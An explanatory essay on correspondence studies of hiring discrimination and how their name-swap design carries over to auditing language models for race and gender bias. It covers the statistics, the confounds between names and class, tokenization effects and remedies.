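# What correspondence studies of discrimination teach about testing language models for bias

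## How correspondence studies work and how they were carried over to language models

A correspondence study is a field experiment on discrimination. Researchers send real employers or landlords fictitious written applications that match except for a detail suggesting the applicant's race, gender or other group, then compare the replies. Social scientists have run such experiments for more than fifty years, and many regard the results as the most convincing evidence on discrimination in hiring.

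Since about 2023, researchers have run the same experiment on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate replies to text prompts. In this name-swap test, the researcher gives the model the same job application under two names, such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, asks for a hiring recommendation each time, and checks whether it changes. The test takes its design and much of its authority from the economists' experiments. Whether it deserves that authority depends on what made the original design work.

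### What wage data cannot settle

When Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, took up the question, Black Americans were twice as likely as White Americans to be unemployed, and earned nearly 25 percent less when they had work. Employer prejudice would produce numbers like these. So would differences in schooling or skill that arose long before anyone applied for a job. Economists used to separate the two with a regression, for instance

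$$wage_i = \alpha + \beta X_i + \gamma R_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $X_i$ holds what the researcher knows about worker $i$'s qualifications, $R_i$ is 1 for a Black worker and 0 for a White one, and $\gamma$ is the racial difference that remains after the equation has accounted for $X_i$. They read a negative $\gamma$ as discrimination.

The estimate can be wrong because $X_i$ leaves out some of what the employer knows. A labor force survey records schooling and perhaps occupation, while the employer has read the cover letter and met the applicant. If something the employer saw affects pay and differs on average between the groups, $\gamma$ includes its effect. It can then overstate or understate discrimination, and researchers can never prove that their list of control variables is complete. Neumark (2012) writes in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that the "unexplained"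 difference cannot be called discrimination in that case.

Occasionally a change in hiring practice provides better evidence. Goldin and Rouse compared how women fared in orchestra auditions before and after orchestras began to hide the players from the jury. But such changes are rare, and a researcher cannot arrange one for the clerical job market in Chicago.

### From live testers to paper applicants

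Audit studies use applicants who have been made alike, so researchers don't have to measure the differences between them. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered these studies, which send live, trained testers to the same seller or employer, in the 1970s. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* recounts a well-known case in which Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. The testers were all between 28 and 32, wore similar sportswear, arrived in similar rented cars and had memorized answers to the questions a dealer was likely to ask. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men did.

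Job-market audits went further and matched testers on height, weight, dialect and hairstyle. But two trained adults still differ in dozens of ways that an interviewer may notice and a researcher may miss. The testers also knew what the study was for. In one project, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects a cold reception can unintentionally provoke one, especially since he doesn't need the job. Live testers are also expensive, so studies used only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could skew the overall result. Results did differ from pair to pair.

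Correspondence studies replace in-person testers with written applications from fictitious people. British researchers had been sending out matched applications since around 1970, and Bertrand and Mullainathan built on their method. The researcher controls everything the employer sees, no tester can behave in a way that favors the hypothesis, and faxing an application costs very little. But a fictitious applicant cannot attend an interview, so the experiment ends at the callback, the employer's first positive response.

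### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads from the Sunday papers in Boston and Chicago, for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They needed realistic dossiers (the application material that stays fixed while the name varies) that didn't belong to any real person. They took résumés that job seekers had posted online, removed the names, and moved the careers between cities. For example, they sent Chicago employers a Boston history with Chicago schools and employers substituted. They sorted the résumés into a weaker and a stronger pool, and gave the stronger ones extras such as a certificate, an honor or volunteer work.

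The name was the cue that let a decision maker infer which group a person belonged to. The two economists searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then tested each name on thirty people in public places in Chicago and discarded those that many people did not associate with the intended group. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, because many people did not perceive them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

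The researchers sent 4,870 résumés in all. Most ads received four different ones, two from each pool, and the researchers randomly chose which résumé in each pool would carry a Black-sounding name. They could identify an applicant's race, sex, city and quality group from the voice mailbox that received the callback.

| Résumés | Callbacks, White-sounding names | Callbacks, Black-sounding names | Gap in favor of White-sounding names |
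|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 points |
| Women's names | 9.89% | 6.63% | 3.26 points |
| Men's names | 8.87% | 5.83% | 3.04 points |
| Weaker pool | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 points |
| Stronger pool | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 points |

Applicants with White-sounding names needed to send about ten résumés to get one callback, while those with Black-sounding names needed to send about fifteen. A White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback as much as an estimated eight additional years of experience. A better résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for applicants with White-sounding names and by 0.51 points for those with Black-sounding names, and the second gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Federal contractors and self-described equal opportunity employers treated the two groups no more equally than other employers did.

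Unlike the regression, the experiment assigned names to résumés at random, so the names caused the gap in callbacks. This shows bias on average, but not whether any particular employer discriminated. In 83 percent of cases, no applicant got a callback; 111 employers favored the White-sounding applicants and 46 favored the Black-sounding ones. Each employer received only four applications, so any one of these outcomes could be luck. Mullainathan later acknowledged this limit of his own study in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019).

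The authors themselves listed other limits. The study measured callbacks rather than job offers, and newspaper ads are only one way to find work. The résumés signaled race only through names, which may also suggest social class. The method spread despite these limits. *Testing discrimination in practice* cites a survey of 30 such studies from 15 countries, and most of the studies point to discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities. It also cites a meta-analysis that found no decline in US hiring discrimination against Black applicants between 1989 and 2015. The chapter warns that studies with null results are less likely to be published.

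### Dislike, guesswork and the law

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might pass over Lakisha. Taste-based discrimination is worse treatment out of dislike, when the employer expects both applicants to be equally productive. Statistical discrimination is the use of group membership to guess at something the dossier leaves out, such as how long a person will stay. Economists call such unstated qualities unobservables. Neumark writes the difference between the groups, when the dossiers match, as

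$$gap = \gamma + \left[E(U_{B}) - E(U_{W})\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the penalty for being Black, negative if there is one, and $E(U_{B})$ and $E(U_{W})$ are what the employer expects of a Black and a White applicant's unobserved characteristics. A correspondence study measures the sum of $\gamma$ and the bracketed term but can't directly separate them. A more detailed application shrinks the bracketed term because it leaves the employer less to guess.

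Taste-based and statistical discrimination are hard to tell apart even with detailed data. A car dealer who quotes Black customers a higher price may dislike them, or may believe that they have fewer competing offers and so will pay more. The distinction matters less in US employment law, which counts both as discrimination because employers may not act on assumptions about how races or sexes differ. Neumark concludes that a correspondence study gives a fair estimate of what the law forbids, provided that the outcome rises linearly with perceived productivity. A callback may not meet this condition, because it is a yes-or-no decision that depends on a cutoff.

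US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, for example a strength test for a desk job. Swapping names on an otherwise identical dossier tests for disparate treatment, or something close to it.

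### A name-swap test from start to finish

Regulators have begun to require audits of hiring algorithms but have said little about how to conduct them. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, proposed using correspondence studies for these audits and tried the method on models that rated applicants for teaching jobs. According to the paper's 2024 version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, they obtained 1,373 applications to a large Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a recorded video interview. About two thirds of these applicants were women, 45 percent were Black and 39 percent were White.

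They began by having one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, rate the real applications without changes, and computed adverse impact ratios. An adverse impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The results depended on which ratings counted as selection. When only a top rating counted, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. When the next rating down also counted, White applicants did better, and at the lowest threshold the groups were about level. The estimates were imprecise, but more precise ones would not have helped much. As in the wage regression, the groups themselves may have differed, with the Black applicants in this pool being stronger or weaker teachers than the White ones.

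In one experiment, researchers turned every résumé and interview into text and removed names, colleges, titles, pronouns and any mention of a husband, a wife or an ethnic background. They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White) and two genders. The 801 applications produced 6,408 dossiers.

They took the names from North Carolina's public voter file. They trained a statistical classifier to predict race and gender from first and last names, and kept the twenty full names per group that it classified most confidently. Choosing first and last names together avoids oddities such as a Korean first name with an Indian surname. According to the *Supplemental Material*, they also drew each applicant's college at random from three similar Texas universities, regardless of race or gender, and matched titles and pronouns to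 the assigned gender. The name is therefore the only cue to an applicant's race, while gender is also signaled by words such as "Ms." and "she".

Next they checked whether the models could infer race and gender from the cue, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan had checked their cue with people on the streets of Chicago. They showed the models the altered applications and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. In the 2024 version, the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time in most cases. Three of the weaker models often refused or wrote nonsense, but when they gave a race or gender, it was nearly always the intended one.

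The main prompt contained a description of the teaching job, the interview and the résumé. The model had to summarize the applicant's strengths and weaknesses in one paragraph, rate professionalism, experience and fit, and finally give a recommendation from 1 ("Definitely would not hire") to 5 ("Definitely would hire"). Only the recommendation was used in the main analysis. The other steps were included because models tend to give better answers when they write out some reasoning first.

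The later version covers eleven models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini), five from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the French company Mistral. All date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

The models rated the female versions of the applications moderately higher than the male ones. They generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions higher than the White ones, though these differences varied more from model to model. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that if an employer had hired everyone above a given rating, the groups' hiring rates would have differed by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cutoff. The gap in Boston and Chicago was about the same size but in the opposite direction.

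The researchers then used GPT-3.5 to test whether the result held under other conditions. They varied the prompt's wording by having another model translate it into a foreign language and back. They also left out the interviews, dropped the request for a summary, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, and told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The gaps in favor of women and minorities changed slightly but persisted. Adjusting for the effect of each name also left the estimates largely unchanged, so the gaps were not due to a few unusual names.

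Language models sometimes give no usable answer, a problem with no close counterpart in the 2004 study. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B failed in this way about a quarter of the time, and it failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian names than for White ones. An analyst who drops the failures is therefore comparing two sets of applications that were filtered differently. The other ten models failed too rarely for this to matter.

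Post-training may explain why a program would favor the groups that employers have tended to pass over. At this stage, developers adjust a finished model's behavior, partly to remove bias. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis and have no direct evidence for it. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which funded the study, cautions against treating the reversal as a "fairness fix", since it may be an overcorrection.

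Results from other tests differ even in the direction of the bias. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, such as how to negotiate for a car. Across 42 prompt templates, the advice was worse for names common among minorities and women, and worst for those of Black women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that a May 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo favored White-sounding names in callbacks by 2.12 percentage points, a wider gap than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters had measured at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gaebler and colleagues tested an early 2024 version of the same model on a different task and found a gap in the opposite direction. Among the models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* released from July 2024 on, none significantly favors White-sounding names; they show either no gap or one in favor of Black-sounding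 names. Quoting any of these numbers as the bias of language models in general would be rash.

### What changes when the subject is a model

Mullainathan has studied discrimination by both people and algorithms, and he compares the résumé study to a covert operation. He and Bertrand spent months collecting ads every day, faxing résumés, setting up phone lines and waiting before they had any data. When he and his colleagues later examined an algorithm that allocates health care, they could in effect test how it would treat a given patient, and do so hundreds of thousands of times. In a 2018 paper, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms can make it "far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred".

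Part of the advantage is that a researcher can watch the same applicant under both names. Write $Y_i(W)$ for the verdict on dossier $i$ under a White-sounding name and $Y_i(B)$ for the verdict under a Black-sounding one. An employer who got the same résumé twice under different names would smell a rat, so Bertrand and Mullainathan never saw both values for one employer and one résumé. They had to compare averages over different résumés and rely on the random draw to even out the quality. A model has no memory of the previous prompt unless someone supplies it, so the tester can observe both values and average the differences directly:

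$$\widehat{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(W) - Y_i(B)\right]$$

A weak dossier is weak under either name, and its weakness cancels.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo figures in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* show the benefit of pairing verdicts. In 953 pairs the verdict was yes for the White-sounding name and no for the Black-sounding one, and in 443 pairs it was the reverse. That difference of 510 pairs, together with a gap of 2.12 percentage points, implies roughly 24,000 pairs in all. The verdict was therefore the same under both names in about 94 percent of pairs, and the whole gap comes from the other 6 percent. Without pairing, a study would have to detect that gap amid the ordinary variation among applicants.

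A researcher can also put the same question to the same decision maker again. With models this is partly a necessity, because they usually choose their words with some randomness, and an unchanged prompt can produce a different rating. In the pilot runs for the Texas study, ratings of one application varied by around half a point on the five-point scale, while the researchers hoped to detect group differences of a tenth of a point. Averaging over many pairs makes this possible by reducing the noise. If half a point is the standard deviation of a single rating, it contributes $0.5 \times \sqrt{2}/\sqrt{801}$, or about 0.025 points, to the standard error of an average difference over 801 pairs. Studies that sent live testers to car dealerships could not achieve that precision.

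The 2004 study averaged over more than a thousand employers, so it could not show that any particular one discriminated. A name-swap test examines a single decision maker, the model, so any gap can be attributed to it. But the gap is established only for the version and prompt tested, and a company that buys the model will write its own prompt and may get a new version next month.

Gaebler and colleagues' study also did not test a real employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up applications to employers in Boston and Chicago who believed they were filling a job. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications to a Texas district, but they built the rating procedure themselves, and as far as they know, the district uses no algorithm to rate its applicants.

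### From a changed answer to a charge of discrimination

Suppose a model rates an application 4 under the name Emily Walsh and 3 under the name Lakisha Washington. Concluding that the model discriminates by race requires several further claims, and any of them can be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. The name caused the change. A model that gives a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next will sometimes do so just when the name changes.
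2. The name worked through race. Lakisha Washington may also sound younger or poorer than Emily Walsh, or merely be a rarer name in the text on which the model trained.
3. The gap does not depend on how strong the dossiers are or where the cutoff lies. The Texas adverse impact ratios changed direction when the bar moved by one point, although those came from real applicants and not from swapped names.
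4. The format of the question did not create the gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons survived statistical correction, and switching between rating and ranking had effects that rivaled those of the names.
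5. The model behaves the same way in use, where an employer has written the prompt and a recruiter may overrule the answer.
6. A response to a name is what people mean by an effect of race. *Testing discrimination in practice* treats most audits as tests of "blindness", that is, of whether the decision maker uses the trait directly. A model can pass such a test and still mark down the jobs, schools or turns of phrase that go with being Black in America; in the Texas pool, hiding the names barely changed the selection ratios.
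7. The difference in treatment is of a kind that the law forbids. Here the direction of the gap is no defense in itself, since a model that adds half a point for Lakisha is treating Emily differently because of her race.

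## What a name conveys besides race

In Massachusetts between 1970 and 1986, 97 percent of White baby girls named Emily had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 56 percent of Black baby girls named Lakisha. An employer who calls Emily and not Lakisha may be reacting to race or to a guess about each woman's upbringing. The employer may also make other guesses, because some names sound old, foreign or unfamiliar. If any of these guesses affects the decision, the gap in callbacks combines its effect with that of race.

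This objection is narrower than it may first appear. Black Americans are poorer on average than White Americans, so even a perfect cue of race could lead an employer to guess at poverty. That would be statistical discrimination, and it would still be discrimination by race. The objection concerns what the name adds. Lakisha may suggest a poorer background than a typical Black woman's, and Emily a richer one than a typical White woman's. An employer who reacted only to that extra difference would treat a Black Emily Walsh no worse than a White one. (Some scholars hold that race is itself a bundle of traits that includes class, which would change what counts as a confound.)

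### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, formally state the requirement that a cue change what people believe about the attribute being studied without changing their beliefs about other attributes. Their main example is a survey that describes a country developing nuclear weapons, calls it either "a democracy" or "not a democracy", and asks whether to attack it. People who read "a democracy" are also more likely to picture a country in Europe, so their answers may partly reflect geography.

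The same notation works for names. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if reader $i$ sees the Black-sounding name and 0 if the reader sees the White-sounding one. Let $D_i$ be the reader's belief about the applicant's race, $B_i$ the reader's beliefs about other unstated matters such as class, age or citizenship, and $Y_i$ the verdict. Researchers want to know the effect of the belief about race, with $B_i$ held fixed:

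$$\tau_i = Y_i(D_i=1) - Y_i(D_i=0)$$

They measure the effect of the name, $E[Y_i(Z_i=1) - Y_i(Z_i=0)]$. To get from one to the other they need information equivalence, the assumption that the name changes beliefs about race and about nothing else that matters:

$$B_i(Z_i=1) = B_i(Z_i=0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Random assignment makes the two sets of résumés alike, but it does not guarantee information equivalence, which concerns what a reader concludes after seeing the name. Information equivalence follows if the name ($Z$) affects the outcome ($Y$) only through the reader's belief about race ($D$), a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. If that restriction holds, and the name shifts beliefs about race in the expected direction, the measured gap has the same sign as the average effect of race among readers whose belief the name changed. If information equivalence fails,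 the gap may have any size or sign, whatever the effect of race.

A small invented example shows how badly this can go. Suppose employers ignore race completely. They call back 12 percent of applicants whom they take to be middle-class and 4 percent of those whom they take to be working-class. Seventy percent of employers assume that Emily is middle-class, and 30 percent assume it of Lakisha. The callback rates are then

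$$\text{Emily: } 0.7 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 4 = 9.6\%$$

$$\text{Lakisha: } 0.3 \times 12 + 0.7 \times 4 = 6.4\%$$

These are almost exactly the rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan found in Boston and Chicago, and here employers who don't care about race produce them. More generally, if $\rho$ is the advantage of being thought White, $\delta$ the advantage of being thought middle-class, and $p_W$ and $p_B$ the shares of employers who assume a middle-class background under each name, then

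$$gap = \rho + \delta\,(p_W - p_B)$$

The second term is zero if the two names suggest the same class, or if class doesn't affect the decision. Much of the dispute over names is about which of these two factors is small.

Dafoe and colleagues also predict which false impressions a cue will create. If readers know roughly which traits go together in the world and update their beliefs accordingly, the experiment will have the same confounds as a study of real-world data. This is a problem for experiments that use names, because readers can infer family background and schooling from a name, and both helped make the wage regression untrustworthy.

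### Who has distinctively Black names

*The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (Fryer and Levitt, 2003) analyzes the records of more than sixteen million births in California from 1961 to 2000. In the 1960s, Black and White parents chose fairly similar names. Within about seven years in the early 1970s, the names diverged sharply, above all in segregated Black neighborhoods. Fryer and Levitt tentatively attribute this change to the Black Power movement. At first, the new names were only weakly related to the parents' means. By the 1980s and 1990s, the mothers who chose them were increasingly likely to be young, poor, unmarried and less educated. An applicant who is thirty in 2026 was born in 1996, well after this link had formed.

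Fryer and Levitt then asked whether an employer can learn anything from a name that isn't in the rest of the résumé. They studied Black women born in 1973 and 1974 who later gave birth in California, comparing those of the same age and education in the same zip code. A woman whose name no White baby shared was 10 percentage points more likely to have been born to a teenage mother, and 9 points more likely to have been born to an unmarried mother, than a woman whose name was equally common among Black and White babies. If these circumstances predict productivity, an employer could gain by screening on names, though Fryer and Levitt note that this would be illegal.

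Fryer and Levitt found little sign that the names themselves did harm. After they accounted for a woman's circumstances at birth, her name had hardly any relation to how her life turned out. The working paper reports no causal effect, while the 2004 journal version more cautiously reports no negative relationship. This result is compatible with the callback experiments. An employer who discriminates will see the applicant's race at the interview anyway, and in one survey they cite, only about a tenth of respondents had found their job through an advertisement.

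Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated the objection that names also convey class, and checked the names they used against birth records. The table gives the percentage of babies whose mothers had at least finished high school.

| Group | Babies with the names in the experiment | All babies in the group |
|---|---|---|
| White girls | 91.7% | 83.9% |
| Black girls | 61.0% | 70.2% |
| White boys | 91.7% | 83.5% |
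| Black boys | 66.7% | 68.9% |

The names in the experiment exaggerated the class difference between the races. The gap in mothers' schooling was about 14 points among all girls, but 31 for the girls' names in the experiment. For boys, it was about 15 points overall and 25 for the names in the experiment.

The names therefore also carried information about class, but the callbacks don't suggest that employers acted on it. If they had, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each race. Instead, the rank correlations between mothers' education and callbacks were negative in all four groups, from −0.03 for White men to −0.60 for Black men. Carrie got more callbacks than Emily (13.1 against 7.9 percent), and Latonya had one of the highest callback rates among Black women's names while Aisha had the lowest, although Emilys and Aishas had better-educated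 mothers than Carries and Latonyas. If the names had mainly suggested a poor background, a better address might have helped applicants with Black-sounding names more than those with White-sounding names, but it didn't.

This is decent but limited evidence against a large class effect. Each group had nine names at most, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A man's name appeared on only about 70 résumés. At a callback rate of 6 percent, that gives each name's rate a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance alone could scramble the ranking. The check also relies on mothers' actual schooling, but employers don't know this and act on their impressions instead.

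### What people read into a name

Those impressions pose a problem for anyone choosing names. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 online respondents which race they associated with various names. He chose the names from New York birth records, which also give the mother's education. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92 percent of the boys with the name have Black mothers, but 13 percent of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 57 percent of Jabaris'. Overall, respondents were less likely to recognize a name as Black if educated Black mothers favored it. For example, they recognized DaShawn and Tanisha more readily than Jalen and Nia.

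A name therefore "sounds Black" partly because it suggests a low social class. Barlow and Lahey (2018) found in *What Race Is Lacey?* that student raters were four times as likely to call a White name Black when they thought the mother was uneducated as when they thought she was highly educated. This undermines the usual safeguard of testing names in advance and keeping those that people most reliably place in the intended group. Such a test strengthens the racial cue, but it probably also selects names that suggest a poor background.

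A name can suggest age as well as race and class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, confirmed the class association in five surveys, the largest with 5,631 respondents. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly suggest an age, and that older-sounding names are much more likely to seem White. People's guesses matched the names' real average birth years poorly, so researchers can't use birth records to determine how old a name sounds.

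Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, collected such impressions and then checked whether they affected anyone's behavior. About 65 people rated each of twelve names. Six of them show how much the impressions vary:

| Name | Seen as the intended group | Seen as working-class | Seen as a citizen by birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Miller (White) | 91% | 12% | 84% |
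| Nicholas Smith (White) | 86% | 17% | 78% |
| Kobe Jefferson (Black) | 82% | 22% | 91% |
| Jamal Gaines (Black) | 85% | 45% | 80% |
| Joe Martinez (Hispanic) | 81% | 21% | 65% |
| Michael Gonzalez (Hispanic) | 82% | 40% | 52% |

Raters recognized Kobe Jefferson and Jamal Gaines as Black about equally often, but twice as many thought Gaines was working-class. Changing Joe to José before the surnames Garcia and Martinez also raised the share of raters who assumed the man was not a citizen by 19 percentage points. Assumed citizenship matters in this experiment because its emails asked state legislators for help registering to vote.

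### Two experiments on legislators

In October 2018, Landgrave and Weller sent one email to each of 4,460 legislators, posing as a student who had moved away for college. Names that more raters had judged working-class drew fewer replies. The regression estimate implies that the reply rate would be 29 points lower for a name that everybody reads as working-class than for one that nobody does. No two names in the study differed that much, but the difference in perceived class between Ethan Miller and Jamal Gaines implies a drop of about 10 points. When the regression included perceived class, gender and migrant status as well as race, the disadvantage for Black names, which had been small and statistically uncertain, disappeared, but a penalty for Hispanic names remained.

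Four years earlier, Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, had reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of official. They point out that a name may suggest class without biasing the estimate of racial discrimination, if the people who read it don't respond to that suggestion. In terms of the formula above, they argue that $\delta$ is zero, whatever the value of $p_W - p_B$.

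Researchers reanalyzed a 2010 experiment in which state legislators received 6,951 emails under 123 different names. They found about 9.3 million people with the same first names in a national voter database, and combined income, education, housing and turnout into one score for each name. White legislators answered emails from White-sounding names more often. But within each racial group, neither a name's score nor the party leanings of people with that name predicted replies. None of the fifteen correlations was significant, and their average size was 0.10, compared with 0.33 for race. Adding the score to the regression left the racial gaps in place.

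Landgrave and Weller measured what people think when they see a name, but they used only twelve names, so one or two unusual ones could produce the pattern. Butler and Homola used ten times as many. However, their score describes the people who actually have each name, and Johfre's result on age shows that impressions can differ greatly from the records. A poor measure of perceived class would make a real class effect look smaller. Even so, Butler and Homola's evidence makes it hard to believe that class explains most of the racial gap among legislators. It is weaker evidence about employers, who have other reasons to care about an applicant's background.

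### What a model may pick up

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may well have absorbed the same associations between names and class. Most name-swap studies of hiring haven't tested for this. Gaebler and colleagues checked which race and gender their models inferred, but not which class. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models and acknowledge that the names they used have class connotations their design can't separate from race, and that they did not measure how the models perceived those names.

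Salinas and colleagues came closer, though indirectly, by including a scenario specifically to bring out stereotypes about wealth. In it, the user asks how much to offer a named person for a bicycle, a car or a house. The model might suggest a low offer because it infers that the seller needs money, but it could infer this from the seller's race or from the particular name. The choice of names makes these two explanations harder to separate. Salinas and colleagues used the forty first names that Gaddis's respondents had most reliably matched to a race, and these likely include the names with the strongest class associations.

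The confound can work differently with language models. The models in the Texas study rated Black versions of the applications higher, so $\rho$ may be negative. If the names also suggested a poor background and the models rated applicants lower for it, the racial preference for Black applicants was larger than measured. If the models instead rated applicants higher for overcoming disadvantage, some of the apparent racial preference was a response to class.

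Other confounds come from how models process text. A model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and rare words are split into several. Emily is likely to be one token, while a rarer name may be three or four, some of which also occur in unrelated words. The model has also seen the common name far more often in training. It may therefore process the two names differently for reasons unrelated to anyone's attitudes toward the people who have them.

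In Fryer and Levitt's California records, Black children tended to have rarer first names than White children. Nearly 30 percent of Black girls had a first name that no other child born in the state that year had, against 5 percent of White girls. The median Black child shared a name with 23 others, and the median White child with 351. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers simply dislike unusual names, but found that the more common names in each racial group did not systematically get more callbacks. Their result doesn't carry over to a language model, because a rare name is also a different kind of input to it.

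An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate these influences. They swapped first names in questions about everyday social situations and measured the effects of race, ethnicity and gender, of frequency, and of token count, each while controlling for the others. A name's demographic associations and its token count both affected the models' answers. Those models were much smaller than the ones researchers now test on hiring, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. Still, in a test that compares one-token White names with three-token Black names, an effect of token count could look like an effect of race.

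Names that bring a famous person to mind are also a problem, especially for a model, which has read about many more celebrities than most people have heard of. Salinas and colleagues gave every Black-sounding first name the surname Washington and every White-sounding one the surname Becker, and they left out Denzel because of the actor Denzel Washington. Washington is also the name of a president, a city and a state, and whatever a model associates with the word affects all the Black-sounding names and none of the others. The researchers conclude that a few outlying names did not produce the gaps they found, but this applies to the first names and can't rule out an effect of a surname that the whole group shares.

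*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the use of names in language-processing research more broadly, arguing that a name is an error-prone measure of group membership, that the errors are systematic, and that sorting people by name can harm them. The applicants in a name-swap test are invented, so the concern about harm applies less to these tests than to software that labels real people, but the concern about validity still applies. By Gaddis's count, only 19 percent of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. A test that uses names such as Lakisha and Jamal may therefore reveal little about how a model treats a Black applicant called Joshua or Ashley.

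### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to use many names per group, so that the quirks of any one name matter less. A statistical model can also allow for those quirks explicitly. Write the rating of dossier $i$ under name $j$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta R_j + a_i + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $R_j$ is 1 for a Black-sounding name, $a_i$ is the quality of the dossier, and $u_j$ is a random effect, the amount by which name $j$ departs from the average of its group. If these departures have a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$ and there are $m$ names in each group, they contribute $\sigma_u\sqrt{2/m}$ to the standard error of the gap. Suppose $\sigma_u$ is a tenth of a rating point. One name per group then contributes 0.14 points, five names 0.06 and twenty names 0.03. Running more applications under the same names doesn't reduce this at all. A study with one name per group could not reliably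 detect a gap of a tenth of a point, even with a million résumés.

But random effects only capture how names differ within a group. If all twenty Black-sounding names suggest a working-class childhood, $\beta$ includes the effect of class, and the researcher gets a precise estimate of race and class combined. The small name effects in Gaebler and colleagues' study are mild evidence that class doesn't explain the results, because if it did, names that differ in class should have received different ratings. The strength of this evidence depends on how widely class varies among their names, which a classifier had easily sorted by race.

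Another approach is to state the applicant's background in the dossier and vary it independently of the name. Half of the dossiers for Emily and half of those for Lakisha might mention a scholarship for students whose parents didn't attend college. Dafoe and colleagues tested this kind of remedy on people and found that it corrects beliefs about the details supplied and closely related ones, but doesn't change other beliefs. Asking people to consider the case in the abstract didn't work. Dafoe and colleagues also devised their own method, which is to describe a situation in which chance decides the trait, but there is no obvious way to do that for race.

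*Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* points out another weakness of adding details in email experiments. The recipient sees the name in the address line and may delete the message before reading about the sender's background. Tests of language models avoid this problem because a model receives the whole prompt before it answers. But the kind of detail still matters. In Salinas and colleagues' tests, a number that bore directly on the answer, such as the car's estimated value, removed the gaps in most scenarios, while verbal details had no consistent effect and sometimes widened the gaps.

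Stating applicants' class background also changes what the test measures. The gap between applicants may be smaller when résumés state their class than when they leave it out, as ordinary résumés do. An employer who wants to know what will happen to ordinary résumés needs to measure the gap without the stated background as well.

Researchers can match names on perceived class without changing the dossier by using validated name lists, which record what survey respondents inferred from each name. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides perceived race for 1,000 first names, and ratings on 26 social and personal traits for 336 of them. The trait ratings vary widely even among names of the same race and gender, which gives researchers a range of names to choose from. *Validated Names Selection* (Crabtree, Kim, Gaddis and colleagues, 2023) is a similar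 database of 600 names that 4,026 respondents rated for race, citizenship, income and education.

Matching names on class can weaken the signal of race, because Gaddis found that fewer people recognize middle-class-sounding Black names as Black. Suppose that 90 percent of readers take one name to be Black, 60 percent take another to be Black, and nobody takes the White comparison name to be Black. A true penalty of 5 points would show up as 4.5 points with the first name and 3 with the second. If information equivalence holds, the researcher can correct for this by dividing the gap by the share of readers who recognized the cue. Using names from a list doesn't guarantee that anyone has matched them. Vohra and Ravikiran took their forty names from Elder and Hayes's database and still list class as a confound.

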